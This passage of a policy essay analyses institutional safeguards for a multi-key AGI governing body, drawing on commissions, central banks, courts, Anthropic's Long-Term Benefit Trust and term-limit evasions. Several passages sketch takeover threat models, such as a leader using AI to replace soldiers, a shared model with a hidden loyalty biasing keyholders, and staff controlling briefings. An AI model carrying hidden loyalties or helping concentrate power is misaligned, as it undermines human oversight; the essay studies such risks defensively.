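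More recent findings are less encouraging. Feinstein and Zaring (2024) find that commissioners other than the chair have been leaving even faster in the last decade, perhaps because of court decisions hostile to independent agencies. In *The Independent Agency Myth* (2023), Devins and Lewis themselves conclude from surveys of 554 political appointees and 4,776 career executives that staggered terms, party balancing and for-cause protection do not shield agencies from presidential control. Such surveys can show whether officials think a president has influence, but they cannot separate the effect of staggering from that of the other rules. Devins (2026), in *The Executive's Takeover of Independent Agencies*, argues that political give-and-take matters more than agency design or the Supreme Court's rulings on dismissal.

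The two findings are compatible. Staggering can delay a president's majority by a year or two and still fail to keep the agency independent for the rest of the presidency. It also doesn't stop a president from pressuring members whom someone else appointed. *By Loyalty and Leverage* (Cain, 2026) finds that presidents have influenced the Federal Reserve through direct meetings.

### Courts and company boards

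A government can get around individual terms without adding seats if it decides for itself which appointments count, as happened with Poland's Constitutional Tribunal. The tribunal's 15 judges serve nine years each. In 2015 the outgoing parliament elected five judges, two of them to seats that were not yet vacant. The president, an ally of the newly elected government, refused to swear in any of the five, and the new parliament elected five others. The tribunal ruled that three of the original five had been validly elected, but those three never took their seats.

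Some companies stagger their directors' terms and others elect the whole board every year, so company boards allow a comparison that the US commissions do not. On a typical staggered board, shareholders elect a third of the directors each year for three-year terms, so an outsider who wants a majority has to win at two annual meetings.

*The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards* (Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian, 2002) examined hostile bids for US companies between 1996 and 2000. It estimated that an effective staggered board raised an average target's chance of staying independent from 34 percent to 61 percent. No bidder in the sample overcame such a board by winning elections. A bidder could in principle have taken control that way in little more than a year, but even that delay was a strong deterrent.

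In 2010 Air Products, an industrial gas company, tried to shorten the wait for control of its rival Airgas. It won three of the nine seats on Airgas's board in September, and shareholders approved its proposal to hold the next annual meeting in January, only four months later. Delaware's Supreme Court enforced the delay, striking down the change because it would have cut directors' terms short. The three directors Air Products had nominated then sided with the rest of the board against its bid.

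Scholars disagree about whether staggered boards benefit shareholders. Bebchuk and Cohen (2005) linked them to lower company value, Cremers, Litov and Sepe (2017) found that value rose after companies adopted them, and Amihud, Schmid and Solomon (2018) found no significant effect. The founders of an AGI body would care less about this than about the delay that staggered terms create. But the analogy is limited because a staggered company board keeps outsiders away, which can protect a chief executive who already dominates the directors.

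Staggered terms are graded *supported under conditions*, based on the overall evidence. They slow a leader's efforts to pack the body if the leader did not choose the founding members, cannot dismiss members or add seats, and cannot overrule the court that enforces the terms.

### A six-year delay at the pace of AI

AI could change a great deal in the six years a leader might need to fill six of nine seats. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of the tasks that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would take. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace held, it would double 20 times in six years, growing about a million-fold. Even in the single year between two expiries, it would grow tenfold.

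The estimate of the pace is fairly robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, and the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. That would still mean 18 to 22 doublings in six years. It is much less certain that the trend will continue for that long. Progress has also been faster on tasks that a computer can check than on those that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful.

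Rapid AI progress could make packing the board unnecessary. A leader who can replace soldiers and officials with AI after two years has little reason to wait six years for a compliant board. Staggered terms would still deny that leader the board's formal consent, but this matters only if the people or machines that carry out orders refuse to act without it.

Long terms would also make mistakes harder to correct. A member chosen for knowledge of today's models could still hold a key nine years later, and a founding government that regretted its choice would have to wait for the term to end. Three-year terms would bring in new expertise faster, but an appointer could gain six seats in 20 to 24 months.

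The best reply is that elections keep the same schedule however fast AI advances. A leader who has to wait six years must get through three US congressional elections and at least one presidential election, and may lose the power to appoint before the sixth seat falls vacant. The delay is useful even if AI is unrecognisable by then, provided that elections still take place and the loser still has to leave office.

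The Federal Reserve is a recent example. In November 2026, four of its seven governors remained from Joe Biden's presidency, although Donald Trump had wanted to replace them with allies. Barro points out in *Fed Board Members* that even Kevin Warsh's arrival as chair had not changed the balance, because he took the seat of another Trump nominee. The four governors' terms run to 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2038. In *Trump can't pack the Fed board with allies now*, Irwin (2026) expects the newly elected Democratic Senate to block any replacement it considers too close to the administration. Jerome Powell's term ends first, in January 2028. If he stays until then, the holdover rule would let him remain until the Senate confirms a successor.

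## Seats filled by independent constituencies

Staggered terms only delay a single appointer from filling most of the seats. Giving the appointments to separate constituencies prevents this permanently, provided that nobody can capture several constituencies together.

Suppose nine governments each choose one member of an AGI body that needs six members' approval to act. A would-be ruler has a 20 percent chance of capturing any given government, perhaps by bribing its leader or helping an ally into office. If the captures are independent, the chance of gaining six or more seats is about 0.3 percent. If one government chose all nine members, the chance would be 20 percent.

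If there is also a 10 percent chance of a shock, such as a war, that raises every government's chance of capture to 80 percent, the total risk of losing six seats rises to 9.4 percent. Nearly all of that risk comes from the shock. Halving each government's ordinary risk would lower the total only to 9.1 percent, while halving the chance of the shock would lower it to 4.9 percent.

The number of appointers matters too. If three constituencies choose three members each, a leader needs to capture only two of them.

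| Who chooses the nine members | Risk of losing six keys, independent captures | Risk with the shared shock |
|---|---|---|
| Nine constituencies, one seat each | 0.3% | 9.4% |
| Three constituencies, three seats each | 10.4% | 18.3% |
| One constituency, all nine seats | 20% | 26% |

Even nine separate appointers protect much less against paralysis. The chance of losing the four keys needed to block a decision is 8.6 percent without the shock and 17.7 percent with it.

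### Central banks

The European Central Bank's Governing Council comes close to the first row of the table. It consists of the six members of the bank's Executive Board and the governors of the 21 euro countries' central banks. Each country chooses its own governor. The EU's heads of government choose the Executive Board by a qualified majority, for non-renewable eight-year terms. The six board members and only 15 of the governors vote at any one time, so a government that captured its own central bank would gain at most one of the 21 votes.

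Even the largest country has not controlled the European Central Bank's Governing Council. In September 2012 the council approved a plan to buy the bonds of struggling governments over the opposition of Jens Weidmann, head of Germany's Bundesbank. But the bank's president, Mario Draghi, had promised in July to do "whatever it takes" to save the euro, before the council had agreed on a plan. Members who did not owe their seats to Draghi could still have rejected the plan, though by then a refusal might have set off a panic. The chair of an AGI body could put colleagues in the same position by announcing a deployment before they voted.

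The Federal Reserve's regional banks are less independent of the centre. Twelve people vote on interest rates: the seven governors, whom the US president appoints, and five of the twelve Reserve Bank presidents. Six directors of each Reserve Bank choose its president for a five-year term, subject to approval by the Board of Governors in Washington. The region's commercial banks elect three of those directors, and the Board appoints the other three.

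Whoever controls four of the Federal Reserve Board's seven governors can veto every Reserve Bank president. All twelve presidents' terms end on the same day, so a hostile Board could refuse to reappoint any of them. At the latest opportunity, in December 2025, the Board unanimously reappointed eleven presidents after a year in which Trump had pressed for lower rates. The twelfth was retiring.

From the end of 2005 until September 2024, Reserve Bank presidents voted against interest-rate decisions dozens of times, while no governor did. Separate selection probably explains part of the difference, although governors also have a custom of supporting the chair. The dissenters lost each time, so their record is better evidence of independent judgement than of power to stop a leader.

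### Courts and the bodies that choose judges

Italy's Constitutional Court has 15 judges, each limited to one nine-year term. The president of the republic appoints five, parliament elects five, and the country's highest courts elect five. Parliament needs a two-thirds majority, or three-fifths after the third ballot, so a governing coalition usually has to bargain with the opposition.

Silvio Berlusconi tested this arrangement. While he was prime minister and facing criminal cases, parliament twice passed a law protecting holders of the highest offices from prosecution. The court struck down the first in 2004 and the second in 2009. These rulings are stronger evidence that the arrangement works than a long period without conflict would be, because Berlusconi had a parliamentary majority and an obvious personal reason to want a compliant court.

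The three constituencies are not fully independent, since parliament also elects the president, together with regional delegates. A coalition that won both the presidency and three-fifths of parliament could eventually choose ten of the 15 judges. The president's seven-year term makes this harder, because it outlasts the parliament that elected the president. Parliament can also leave the court short of judges by failing to agree on candidates. In early 2025 the court had only 11 judges, the minimum it needs to decide cases, until parliament filled the four empty seats.

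Governments in Hungary and Poland gained influence over judges by changing who appointed them. Until 2012, judicial appointments in Hungary were supervised by a council of 15, including nine judges elected by other judges. The ruling party, Fidesz, held two-thirds of the seats in parliament and moved most of the council's powers to the president of a new National Judicial Office, elected by parliament for nine years. Parliament chose Tünde Handó, who was married to a prominent Fidesz politician. A weaker council of judges survived. In 2019 it asked parliament to dismiss Handó, but parliament refused.

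Poland's government was able to change who fills most seats on the National Council of the Judiciary, which proposes new judges, with an ordinary statute. The constitution reserved 15 of the council's 25 seats for judges but did not specify who would choose them. Other judges had always elected them. A 2017 law gave the choice to the lower house of parliament, which replaced the sitting members in 2018, before their terms were due to end. The number of members chosen by parliament rose from six to 21. The founders of an AGI body could avoid this gap by naming each appointer in the treaty and requiring every constituency's consent to change one.

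Slobodan Milošević gained influence over Yugoslavia's collective presidency by capturing constituencies, without changing the number of votes. The presidency had one member from each of six republics and two Serbian provinces. Between October 1988 and March 1989, Milošević's supporters forced out the leaders of Vojvodina and Montenegro, and Serbia stripped Kosovo of most of its autonomy, which gave him influence over four of the eight seats. In March 1991 the army asked the presidency to declare a state of emergency, but Bosnia's member, an ethnic Serb, refused to support the proposal, and it fell short of the five votes it needed. Serbia's assembly then dismissed Kosovo's member, who had broken ranks, and sent a replacement. In May the Serbian bloc stopped Croatia's member, Stipe Mesić, from taking his turn as chair, and in October its four members began to issue decisions without the others.

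The grade for independent constituencies is *supported under conditions*. They can restrain a leader who cannot rewrite the appointment rules and has no single means of capturing or pressuring most of the appointers. It also helps if members have power of their own, as in Chile's junta, whose members headed separate armed services. The evidence comes from a handful of cases, and the balance of power behind the rules may explain some of the restraint. Italy's parties, for example, wrote their rules after fascism, when none of them could be sure of governing.

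### A body that chooses its own successors

Members can also choose their own successors, which removes the outside constituencies. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, uses this method for its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its initial public offering that November, describes the trustees as financially disinterested and the Trust as able to elect and remove most of the company's directors.

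The Trust elects four of the seven directors. Its appointees first became a majority in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, would join the board. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds a special share with 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote, enough to elect the other three directors. No founder can use that share alone. If most of the continuing founders cannot agree, the share's votes generally follow those of the ordinary voting shares (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

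Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, gives the trustees' terms from the final prospectus. The Trust has five positions, one of which was vacant when the company filed the prospectus. Trustees appoint new trustees by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating committee. They serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals. In October the four trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, a global health executive and the Trust's chair; Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair; and Christopher Stubbs, an astrophysicist.

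The trustees advise the company but have no authority over its strategy or daily management. Under the charter in force before the share sale, Anthropic also had to warn the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) infers that the warning would give the Trust time to act through its directors.

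An empty seat can undo the Trust's majority. One of its four directors resigned in May 2026, and loops found the seat still vacant in early October. The vacancy left three directors on each side, and the charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie. The Trust could have restored its majority at any time by filling the seat.

Company leaders also have some involvement in selecting trustees. Anthropic describes the trustees as choosing new colleagues "in consultation with the company". Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario Amodei's sister, sits on the nominating committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that one trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August to become an Anthropic executive. These links don't prove that the company controls the Trust,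 but trustees who might later want a job at Anthropic have a reason to avoid conflict with it.

Critics have mainly questioned whether Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could win a dispute. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before the share sale, points out that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Lawyers who worked on the Trust had described this power in 2023 as a failsafe against the trustees. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the later filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He also sees the Trust as a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety.

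Others object to the secrecy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report in German, noted days before the filing that the Trust operated under unpublished provisions. Outsiders therefore could not check how large a majority was needed to override it.

Without a failsafe, nobody could correct a captured Trust. Three like-minded trustees could fill vacancies with allies and, if renewals also need a majority vote, replace both of their colleagues within a year. They could then elect four of Anthropic's seven directors indefinitely.

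A nine-seat AGI body would have a similar weakness if it filled vacancies by simple majority. Five allies would be one key short of authorising a major act under a 6-of-9 rule, but they could gain the sixth by appointing another ally to the next vacant seat. Requiring six keys for appointments would prevent this, but would leave more seats empty.

No public conflict has yet shown whether the Trust could hold out against Anthropic's founders. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recalls that OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Altman returned four days later, after a staff revolt and pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left.

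### Allied governments as constituencies

Allied governments would choose the keyholders in MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI. He argues that such a coalition would resist authoritarianism because the partners would fear one another and the median leader would be moderate. Forethought adds in *AGI and World Government* that if one government becomes more authoritarian, the others can oppose it.

The earlier example shows roughly how much the median helps. If each of nine leaders independently has a 20 percent chance of wanting to rule as an autocrat, the median leader wants to only if at least five of them do, which has a chance of about 2 percent. With the shared shock, the median still helps, but less. The chance is 11.6 percent, compared with 26 percent for a leader picked at random.

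Weighted votes remove much of the protection that the median provides, because that protection depends on every leader counting equally. The United States would hold most of the equity, so the median vote on ordinary decisions would always be American, whatever the other eight leaders wanted. Forethought defends unequal votes on the grounds that one vote per country would give about 100 smaller countries at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States.

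The partners' fear of one another helps only if they can turn it into enforceable rules. Forethought suggests the other countries form a coalition before they negotiate with the United States. They could threaten to withhold chips or the lithography machines that make them. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines. The threat is strongest at the start, because an embargo would take longer to have an effect once the project has filled its data centres, and AGI might help the United States build substitutes.

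The original Intelsat is a mildly encouraging precedent. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) reports that the United States started in 1964 with 60.1 percent of the votes and a guaranteed minimum of 50.5 percent. Fourteen types of important decision required another 12.5 percent, so the United States needed the support of at least some European members. For budgets, launches and a few other matters, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that share, so with their support the United States could then proceed without any European votes.

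In practice, Intelsat's members made most decisions unanimously. The permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American share at 40 percent and took management away from COMSAT, the company the US government had created to run the system. The United States thus gave up its majority, as it had expected to when it promised to renegotiate. But giving up control of AGI would be a much larger sacrifice, because AGI could let a president rule without soldiers or officials, which satellites could not.

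An American president could also pressure all eight partners at once. Several of them depend on the United States for their defence, and four share its Five Eyes intelligence network. Their leaders could hand over their keys without wanting an autocracy if they decided that refusing was too dangerous. This pressure is the shared shock from the example, and adding more governments with the same dependence would do little to reduce it.

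A rival government would be less exposed to that pressure. China, which would share control with the United States under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, would have little reason to help an American president become a dictator, even though China is authoritarian. MacAskill prefers democracies partly because their citizens are less drawn to strongmen. Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join. For founders worried about one person holding every key, a rival's independence may matter more than an ally's better values, though it would also make deadlock more likely.

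Another weakness is that governments can recall their representatives, so one who resists can expect the treatment Kosovo's member received. EU law guards against this at the European Central Bank by forbidding governments to instruct national central bank governors, giving governors terms of at least five years and letting them challenge a dismissal at the EU's Court of Justice. When Latvia suspended its governor during a bribery investigation in 2018, the court overturned the suspension because Latvia had not supplied enough evidence.

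Governments would probably not give a veto over military AI to an official they could never recall, but they might accept a rule that a recall needs the legislature's consent. In most of MacAskill's nine founding countries, the government normally has a parliamentary majority or can assemble one, so the rule would make little difference unless it required a two-thirds vote or the opposition's agreement.

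AI could also make the constituencies less independent in a way that central banks and courts never faced. If all nine governments used the same model to brief their representatives, a hidden loyalty in that model could bias every keyholder at once. Using models from different developers would reduce this risk, but if the body had a monopoly on the most capable systems, its members might have no comparable alternative.

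## Rotating the chair and limiting time in office

Independent constituencies decide who joins a body, but they have little say over a member who becomes its chair and stays for decades. Founders can respond with three rules, which are often confused. A rotating chair passes to another member on a fixed date. A non-renewable term limits each member to one spell in office. A lifetime limit caps the total time anyone may serve, even if they leave and return.

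A rotating chair prevents one person from controlling the agenda for long. The agenda can matter even when every decision needs six of nine keys. Suppose the members must decide what to do with a new model, and they form three blocs of three:

| Bloc | Favourite | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Give it to the army | Release it to the public | Keep it locked away |
| B | Release it to the public | Keep it locked away | Give it to the army |
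| C | Keep it locked away | Give it to the army | Release it to the public |

Six of the nine members prefer giving the model to the army over releasing it publicly, six prefer releasing it over storing it, and six prefer storing it over giving it to the army. A chair who wants the army to have the model can begin with a vote between release and storage. Release wins that vote, then loses to the army by six votes to three. A chair who wants storage can get it by starting with a vote between the army and release. Members could prevent this by voting against their real preferences in the first round, but only if they knew the order of the votes and one another's views.

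Non-renewable terms, like those of Italy's constitutional judges, limit the time a member has to build a following and remove the incentive to seek favor with whoever controls reappointments.

A lifetime limit is meant to discourage leaders from clinging to office by leaving them no lawful way to get another term. But it can have the opposite effect, because a leader who can never return may decide that breaking the rule is worth the risk.

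### How often leaders outstay their limits

Most of the evidence comes from presidents. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2010), in *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits*, studied 644 leaders since 1875 who faced a limit. Of these, 292 left before reaching it, 281 left on time and 71 stayed past it. One in five of the 352 who reached the limit overstayed.

*The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) traced 234 incumbents in 106 countries since 2000. About a third of those who reached the end of their term tried to stay, and outside the strongest democracies about half did. Two-thirds of all attempts succeeded, which implies that about 22 percent of those who reached the end of their term overstayed, close to the longer-run figure.

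None of these leaders simply ignored the constitution. Versteeg and colleagues sorted the 60 attempts by their main method, and each method probably has an equivalent in an AGI body.

| Method | Attempts | Successes | Equivalent in an AGI body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 | Members vote to lengthen their own terms |
| Write a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 | A replacement treaty resets the clock |
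| Ask the courts to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 | A friendly tribunal rules that the limit does not apply |
| Install a successor the leader can control | 6 | 2 | A former chair directs an ally from another post |
| Delay elections | 3 | 3 | Nobody confirms a successor, and a holdover rule keeps the chair in place |

All eight attempts to get around term limits with a new constitution or a delayed election succeeded. The sample is small, but the result should worry anyone drafting a treaty. If the treaty that replaces MacAskill's interim Intelsat for AGI doesn't count time served under the interim agreement, every governor and chair could have their term limits reset.

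Controlling a chosen successor is difficult, though Vladimir Putin managed it with Dmitry Medvedev between 2008 and 2012. Plutarco Elías Calles left Mexico's presidency on time in 1928 and dominated the next three presidents, but the fourth, Lázaro Cárdenas, sent him into exile. In Colombia and Ecuador, hand-picked successors turned against their patrons once they had the powers of the office. Forcing a leader out of the chair can therefore help prevent one-person control even when an ally takes over.

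Versteeg and colleagues found only one court that stopped a leader's attempt to evade term limits. Álvaro Uribe, Colombia's president, had already secured a second term through a constitutional amendment, and Congress then approved a referendum on a third. In February 2010 the Constitutional Court struck down the referendum by seven votes to two because of procedural defects. It also held, by five votes to four, that the change would in effect replace the constitution. Uribe left office even though he was extremely popular and had prevailed at every earlier stage, which makes Colombia unusually good evidence that a limit can restrain a strong leader.

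Niger's court tried the same in 2009, but President Mamadou Tandja dismissed the judges, appointed new ones and ruled by decree. Elsewhere, courts more often helped the incumbent, playing some part in 30 percent of the successful attempts.

Public resistance stopped most of the failed attempts to amend term limits. In Paraguay in 2017, protesters set fire to the Congress building, and President Horacio Cartes gave up his plan to run again. In Burkina Faso in 2014, protesters burned down parliament, and the army then forced President Blaise Compaoré to resign. Resistance can also come from the leader's own side. In Malawi in 2002, a proposal to abolish the presidential term limit fell three votes short after eight members of the president's party campaigned against it.

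A term limit helps protesters because anyone can tell when a leader has stayed past it. *Evasion of Executive Term Limits* (2011), the published version of the study by Elkins and colleagues, suggests that this clarity makes limits easier to enforce. An AGI body would lose much of the benefit if it kept its membership or meetings secret. It would lose still more if AI systems had replaced the soldiers who might otherwise have told a leader to leave.

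These studies don't show how many leaders would have left without a limit. Some of the 281 who left on time were probably too weak or too unpopular to stay. Elkins and colleagues conclude that limits are surprisingly effective, at least in democracies. But democracies also have elections, newspapers and rival parties, which may account for most of the limits' effect.

### Making a limit hold

Founders can try to make a term limit unamendable. Elkins (2021), in *Term-limit evasions and the non-compliance cycle*, counts about twenty constitutions in Latin America and Africa that have done this, including Niger's, and judges that it deters evasion but does not guarantee compliance.

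Honduras had an even stricter rule. Its 1982 constitution limited presidents to one term, made the limit unamendable and removed from public office anyone who proposed changing it. In 2009 the army expelled President Manuel Zelaya from the country for seeking a referendum that might have led to a change. In 2015 the Supreme Court set the limit aside, and President Juan Orlando Hernández won a second term in 2017. Because the limit could not be amended, the easiest way around it was a court ruling.

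Each evasion may also make the next one easier. Elkins finds that leaders who overstayed had about four times the odds of introducing a new constitution as leaders who did not, after allowing for their years in office. Leaders also overstayed somewhat more often in countries that had frequently replaced their constitutions. Elkins's explanation is that citizens learn over time to recognise and defend a constitution, and must start again each time it is replaced. The data fit this explanation but cannot prove it, because unstable politics could cause both the overstaying and the new constitutions. If Elkins is right, an AGI body's rules would be weakest in its first years, which may be when its members gain control of AGI.

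A limit that bars only consecutive terms might meet less resistance, because a president who may come back later has less to lose by leaving. It also gives the successor time to build a separate base of support. About 15 percent of presidential and semi-presidential systems had this kind of limit in 2019, compared with 57 percent that barred any return after two terms.

A break in office can end a leader's hold on power, as it did in Ecuador. Facing street protests in 2015, President Rafael Correa agreed that the abolition of term limits would take effect only after the 2017 election. He stepped aside, apparently expecting to return, but his successor, Lenín Moreno, held a referendum that restored the limits and blocked Correa's return. In Russia, by contrast, Putin installed a placeholder and returned after four years. No systematic test shows which outcome is more common.

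The way votes are counted may matter too. *Legalistic autocrats* (2025) examines compliance in newer democracies by comparing joint voting, in which two legislative chambers pool their votes on an amendment, with split voting, in which each chamber must approve it separately. Elkins and colleagues describe, for example, a push in the Philippine House of Representatives, which then had 254 members, to vote jointly with the 24-member Senate. Amendments need three-quarters of the votes, so 209 representatives could have changed the constitution under joint voting without a single senator, while seven senators could have stopped them under split voting.

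An AGI body has the same choice. If it pools weighted votes, one large member can supply most of the votes an amendment needs. MacAskill's requirement that two-thirds of the founders also agree works like a split vote. This is another reason to restore it to the draft treaty.

Even split voting has a weakness when everyone voting is subject to the limit. A president who wants a third term has to persuade legislators who gain nothing directly from it. But nine members who face the same deadline would all gain by moving it, as UMNO's supreme council did when it postponed the party's elections. Under Bolivia's 1880 constitution, any amendment to the presidential term applied only to later presidents. Elkins and colleagues think this may work better than punishing people who propose changes. An AGI treaty could apply the same rule to every seat, the chair and the director.

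### The limit that China removed

China is the best-known case of a leadership that adopted limits to prevent one-person rule and then dropped them. After Mao Zedong's death in 1976, Deng Xiaoping and other leaders blamed the disasters of Mao's rule on the concentration of power. They introduced fixed terms and retirement ages, and the 1982 constitution limited the president to two consecutive five-year terms.

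Two orderly successions followed. Jiang Zemin gave up the leadership of the Communist Party in 2002 and the presidency in 2003, but kept the military chairmanship until 2004. Hu Jintao handed over all the top posts in 2012 and 2013, after about ten years. In March 2018 the National People's Congress abolished the presidential term limit, with 2,958 of 2,964 votes in favour and two against. Xi Jinping began a third term as party leader in 2022 and as president in 2023.

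The presidential term limit that Xi removed had not restrained China's leaders, according to an article from the London School of Economics (LSE) published before Xi's third term. The presidency is largely ceremonial, and real power lies with the party's general secretary, whose post has never had a term limit. Different people held the two offices when the party re-established them in the early 1980s. Jiang led the party for 13 years. Deng dominated it without holding its top post and helped to bring down three of its leaders.

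The retirement norm was no firmer. Since 2002 the party has generally kept anyone over 67 from starting a new term on its top committee, but LSE notes that this custom emerged after Deng's death and never clearly applied to the general secretary. Jiang had won his final term in that post at 71.

Deng may have done more than any rule to bring about the two successions. He chose both Jiang and Jiang's successor, Hu, who therefore had powerful backing. Xi removed one of his likely successors before the end of his first term and did not promote another. By 2018 the presidential term limit was one of the few formal obstacles left to his staying in office, and it was abolished with almost no opposition.

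The article acknowledges that this objection doesn't explain why Xi bothered to change the constitution if the presidency mattered so little. Versteeg and colleagues offer a plausible answer. The Chinese government regularly violates the constitution's guarantee of free speech without amending it, because people can argue about what free speech requires, but they can't argue about whether a president has served ten years. Staying on under the old text would have been an obvious breach, and stepping down would have put someone else in a visible national office.

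China's experience is therefore weak evidence that term limits restrain a dominant leader, but good evidence that founders can apply them to the wrong post. If an AGI body limited only its chair to one year, the same person could go on to run the data centres, and then the programme that grants access to the strongest model. A limit would be harder to evade if it covered every post with authority over weights, training or access, and counted a person's total time across those posts.

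### Switzerland, San Marino and Florence

Switzerland rotates the chair of its government, the Federal Council. Each year parliament elects one of the council's seven ministers as president, and the constitution forbids a second consecutive year. The president runs meetings and can break a tie but cannot give orders to the other six, and all seven keep their ministries. Ministers can be re-elected to the council indefinitely, so rotating the chair does not limit their total time in office.

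Nobody has turned the Swiss presidency into personal rule since the modern state began in 1848, but rotation is not the only reason. Parliament elects each minister separately, several parties share the seats, and voters can overturn laws by referendum. A minister who wanted to dominate would have faced these obstacles even if the chair had been permanent.

San Marino rotates faster, with two captains regent serving together as heads of state for six months. Each can veto the other, and neither may return to the post for three years. Citizens can file complaints about their conduct after they leave. The practice dates from the thirteenth century, and the regents kept changing twice a year under the Fascist party's dictatorship from 1923 to 1943. The party's leader, Giuliano Gozi, ran foreign affairs throughout. He served as regent several times but did not need the post to stay in charge.

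Florence combined rapid rotation with a voting threshold like that of a multi-key body. Its chief executive body, the Signoria, had nine members who served for two months, and a decision needed six votes. Officials picked the members by drawing from bags that held the names of citizens a committee had approved.

For a while the lottery was dangerous to everyone, including the banker Cosimo de' Medici. In 1433 a hostile Signoria exiled him. A year later the draw produced a friendly one, which invited him back. His allies then had the officials in charge of the bags put in only a few reliable names for each draw. Cosimo headed the Signoria for just six months in the next thirty years.

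The city's councils restored a real lottery in 1455 and again in 1465. Each time, the Medici party eventually summoned the citizens to the main square, surrounded them with soldiers and had them approve a return to the managed lists. Because nobody chose the outcome of the draws in 1433 and 1434, they are valuable evidence that a real lottery could remove the most powerful man in Florence. His party thought it worth using troops to prevent another removal. Once the party controlled the lists, the two-month terms suited it because no official stayed long enough to become a rival.

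If only people with the highest security clearance may chair an AGI body, whoever grants clearances can decide who is eligible without changing the order of rotation. The founders could give that decision to several governments, or let each constituency clear its own member to a shared standard. They would also need to make the handover automatic, so that a bloc could not keep the next chair from taking office by withholding its consent, as Serbia's allies did in Yugoslavia.

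The grade for rotation is *contested*. Switzerland's good record has other explanations, and in San Marino and Florence one person or party gained control while rotation continued on schedule. A limit on total time in office has stronger support and would be graded *supported under conditions* on its own. It works best when it covers the post that holds real power, sitting members cannot extend their own time, and outsiders can see a breach and act on it.

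### Power moves to the people who stay

Rotation also shifts influence to permanent staff. In Florence, Bartolomeo Scala served as chancellor, the head of the city's secretariat, for most of the period from 1465 to 1497, while nearly 200 Signorias held office. Scala knew the files, drafted the letters and owed his career to the Medici.

Modern governments have slowed rotation for the sake of continuity. For much of the period before 1914, the Swiss president also ran the foreign ministry for the year, so it had a new head every January. The Swiss eventually separated the jobs, and Giuseppe Motta ran the ministry from 1920 to 1940. Foreign policy became steadier, but Motta had far more influence over it than any annual president could have had. In 2009 the European Union similarly replaced the six-month rotating chair of its leaders' summits with a president who serves a term of two and a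 half years, renewable once.

In an AGI body, the director and whoever runs the systems would stay on when the chair rotates. A new chair would depend on them to explain which models exist, what the safety tests found and how long a shutdown would take. If the chair changed every six months, a director who served for eight years would work under sixteen chairs, and could put off instructions they disliked until the next chair took over.

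The staff might also control what the members see, by deciding which test results go into a briefing and perhaps which computers appear in the inventory. If AI systems did most of this work, the few engineers who write the systems' instructions and hold the administrator passwords would be the ones who stayed through each rotation. Even if the nine keyholders rotated on schedule for years, those engineers could become the only people who understood what the body was doing.

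The Swiss arrangement could reduce this danger. If members serve long terms and take the chair for a year each, every chair after the first few will already know the organisation well. The next chair could spend the preceding year as deputy, with the same access to logs and staff as the chair. Members would also need technical advisers whom the director cannot hire or dismiss.

The director needs a limit as well. Scher and colleagues would limit their Director-General to eight years, which is a better start than limiting only the chair. Extending limits to senior engineers would be more disruptive, because few people could replace them on an AGI project. It may be enough to rotate the most sensitive duties, such as approving administrator access or checking the logs, among engineers who keep their jobs.

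## Keeping security command and executive office in different hands

A director who stays in office through sixteen chairs can stall any of them, and can also intimidate them if the director runs the body's security. Someone who both sets policy and commands the guards, the investigators or the army can search a colleague's office, withdraw their security clearance or order their arrest. The colleague still holds a key but can no longer safely refuse to use it.

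An incompatibility rule puts policy and security in different hands, which is meant to make it safe for members to refuse. Fear can help a leader as much as loyalty does. If each of the other eight members has a 10 percent chance of going along with an abuse, the chair almost never gets the five extra keys. If fear raises that chance to 30 percent, the chair succeeds 6 percent of the time, and if it raises it to 50 percent, the chair succeeds 36 percent of the time.

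It takes four members to block the chair, so members are safest when they refuse together. A chair who also commands investigators can read members' messages, find out who is wavering, and arrest the first objector before three others join.

Separating the two posts does little if the chair can dismiss the security chief at will. A security chief may also push the chair aside. In Iraq after 1968, Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr was president while his deputy, Saddam Hussein, controlled the security services. Saddam forced al-Bakr out in July 1979. Within days he had dozens of senior party members arrested, and several of his colleagues on the ruling council were later executed.

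### Vice-presidents and defence ministers in Africa

The broadest evidence on this kind of separation comes from African dictatorships. In *Constraining Dictatorship*, Meng collected data on constitutions and cabinets in 46 sub-Saharan countries from 1960 to 2010. She looked for four constraints: a vice-president or prime minister who stayed in the post, a defence minister other than the leader, a constitutional rule on succession, and a term limit.

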